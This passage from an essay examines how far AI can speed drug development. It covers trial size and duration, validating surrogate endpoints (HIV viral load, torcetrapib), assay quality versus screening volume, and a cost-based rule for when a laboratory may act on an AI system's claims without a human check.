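patients in each, where Δ is the difference the drug makes and σ is the standard deviation between patients. A drug that improves the outcome by 0.2 standard deviations needs about 400 patients per group, while one that improves it by 0.8 needs 25. Better choice of drugs could therefore save a great deal of money and recruitment time.

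Running work in parallel helps most when a trial is waiting for events that happen suddenly. If each untreated or treated person has, on average, a chance *λ* of the event per year, *N* people produce *d* events in about

*T* = *d* / (*Nλ*) years

so doubling the number of people halves the wait. The main trial of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine enrolled more than 43,000 people and recorded 170 cases in under four months.

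Enrolling more patients to shorten a trial helps much less with a slow disease. Suppose the difference between treated and untreated eyes grows steadily with time and the measurement noise stays the same. A trial half as long would measure half the difference and need four times as many patients. Cutting the two-year pegcetacoplan trials to six months would have meant enrolling about 20,000 patients instead of 1,258. The shorter trials still would not have shown whether the benefit lasted or late side effects appeared. A more precise instrument could reduce the number of patients needed, which is a reason to take the argument about instruments seriously.

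Evidence since 2024 shows that AI clearly speeds up the start of the process. By one estimate that ITIF cites, Robin took 30 minutes to get through papers that would have taken a person 540 hours, and Claude's search for ART took less than a day. The later stages have sped up less, if at all. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs, took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug for a lung-scarring disease. In 2025, about four years after choosing the candidate, it published its first evidence that the drug might help patients. The trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, so it could not show that the drug prolongs life.

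None of this refutes Amodei, since a drug whose development began in October 2024 would not normally have reached patients by now. In September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that the ART finding was "preliminary" but predicted "profound progress in the near future" on disease. His original forecast starts from an event that nobody has dated, so a supporter can always say that the forecast period has not begun. The share of AI-designed drugs that pass phase II would be a more useful early sign. If AI finds drugs with larger effects, that share should climb well above 29% several years before approvals increase. The physical limit seems likely to constrain research on slow diseases for some time, and to ease sooner in chemistry and cell biology.

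### Using quick measurements to answer slow questions

A laboratory can shorten the wait for a slow outcome by finding a proxy that predicts it. In medicine, a surrogate is a proxy for how patients feel, function or survive. AI and automated laboratories can help develop candidate proxies by refining an assay over thousands of runs, but validating a proxy still requires data on the slow outcome.

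1. Collect treatments whose effect on the slow outcome is already known, including failures.
2. Measure all of them with the cheap assay, without telling the analysts which ones worked.
3. Fit a rule that predicts the outcome from the assay, and test it on treatments kept out of the fitting.
4. Record the range in which it worked: which diseases, types of drug and sizes of effect.
5. Use the assay alone inside that range, and keep sending a random sample for the slow test.

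The amount of HIV RNA in patients' blood has worked as a surrogate for illness and death in trials of HIV drugs. In the 1990s, researchers compared results across several trials and found that patients whose virus fell further and stayed low were less likely to develop AIDS or die. US regulators then accepted suppression of the virus as the main outcome, usually after 24 weeks for early approval and 48 for full approval. Companies no longer had to wait for enough patients to fall ill, and the drugs that passed such trials have kept people alive.

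Torcetrapib shows that a drug can improve cholesterol levels without helping patients. It raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol particles that ABCA1 helps form, by 72%, and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25%. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, and statins had already shown that lowering LDL prevents them. But in a trial of about 15,000 patients that was stopped early, in 2006, 93 people taking torcetrapib died, compared with 59 in the comparison group. The drug had other effects, including raising blood pressure. LDL had been a good guide to the benefits of statins, but torcetrapib worked in a different way, and no one had validated LDL as a guide for drugs like it.

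Improving the assay can be worth more than testing more candidates. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the assay and the outcome, both measured in standard deviations. If a laboratory tests many candidates and picks the one with the highest reading, its expected true outcome is

*ρ* × *m*

where *m* is the typical height of the best reading above the average, about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. An assay with a correlation of 0.5 therefore finds a better drug among 100 candidates (1.25) than one with a correlation of 0.3 finds among 10,000 (1.16). Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley made this argument in 2016, calculating that a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number tested. This assumes that the readings follow a normal distribution and that the correlation holds among the extreme candidates, where assay artefacts are also most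 common.

Few treatments for dry macular degeneration have worked, so a laboratory does not yet have enough successes to compare with the failures and check whether drugs that raise ABCA1 tend to preserve sight. It could first validate the assay against a more immediate effect, such as lipid export in cells from patients, and limit its claims to that effect.

### When to let an AI act on its record

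An AI's record can help a laboratory decide when to act on its claims without another check. Let *p* be the share of its claims of a given kind that turn out wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, *C* the cost of a check and *d* the share of errors that the check would catch. Skipping the check makes sense when

*p* × *d* × *L* < *C*

The loss, *L*, includes any harm done before someone notices the error, plus the money and effort needed to undo it. A bad recipe can be thrown away, but if an error costs a patient their sight, *L* includes the full harm because the damage can't be reversed.

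The laboratory should use a cautious estimate of *p*, because a short run of successes may be luck. If an AI has made *n* claims of one kind with no errors, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*. The examples below assume that the check would catch every error, and their costs are illustrative, except for that of the $19 million trial.

| Act on the AI's claim by | Loss if wrong | Cost of a check | Highest acceptable error rate | Claims needed without an error |
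|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying one more recipe | $40 | $50 | Any | None |
| Starting a larger cell study | $20,000 | $3,000 | 15% | 20 |
| Starting a pivotal trial | $19 million | $1 million | 5% | About 57 |

An AI could build the record for the cell study in months. At one pivotal trial a year, the record in the last row would take more than 50 years. The loss shown also excludes any harm to patients. Because drugs fail phase III about 42% of the time, no system is likely to have 57 successes in a row. A person should approve every irreversible action, whatever the system's record, because even 57 clean cases cannot rule out a disaster that happens once in 100 cases.

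The evidence suggests that an AI system's good record on claims that are easy to check often doesn't carry over to claims that are hard to check. Kosmos, for instance, was much more accurate on data analysis than on interpretation. ITIF notes that Robin's data-analysis agent scored 47.9% on biostatistics tasks but 15.3% on bioinformatics, although both involve analysing biological data by computer.

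Drug trials come closest to a direct test. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results for AI-discovered drugs. In phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the historical average. In phase II, four of ten did, close to the average. With only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so the drop may be partly chance. Still, a company that had relied on the phase I success rate would have expected almost nine of the ten to succeed.

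Laboratories could test this more cheaply by having AI systems forecast the results of trials that other people are already paying for. Before a trial's results are known, each system would submit a final probability *f* that the trial will meet its main goal. The outcome *o* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the system's score is the average of (*f* − *o*)² across trials, so lower is better. If 29% of the trials succeed, always answering 29% will score about 0.21, and a useful system has to score lower. Comparing these scores with the same systems' accuracy on cell assays would show whether doing well on one predicts doing well on the other.

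The trials have to be unfinished, because a model's training data may include the results of completed ones. Even a good score would cover only drugs that companies had already selected for testing. An AI may do worse on drugs it proposes itself, especially if it chooses them by searching for the highest reading in an assay. It should therefore also forecast how its own candidates will do in patients, and building that part of its record will take as long as the trials.
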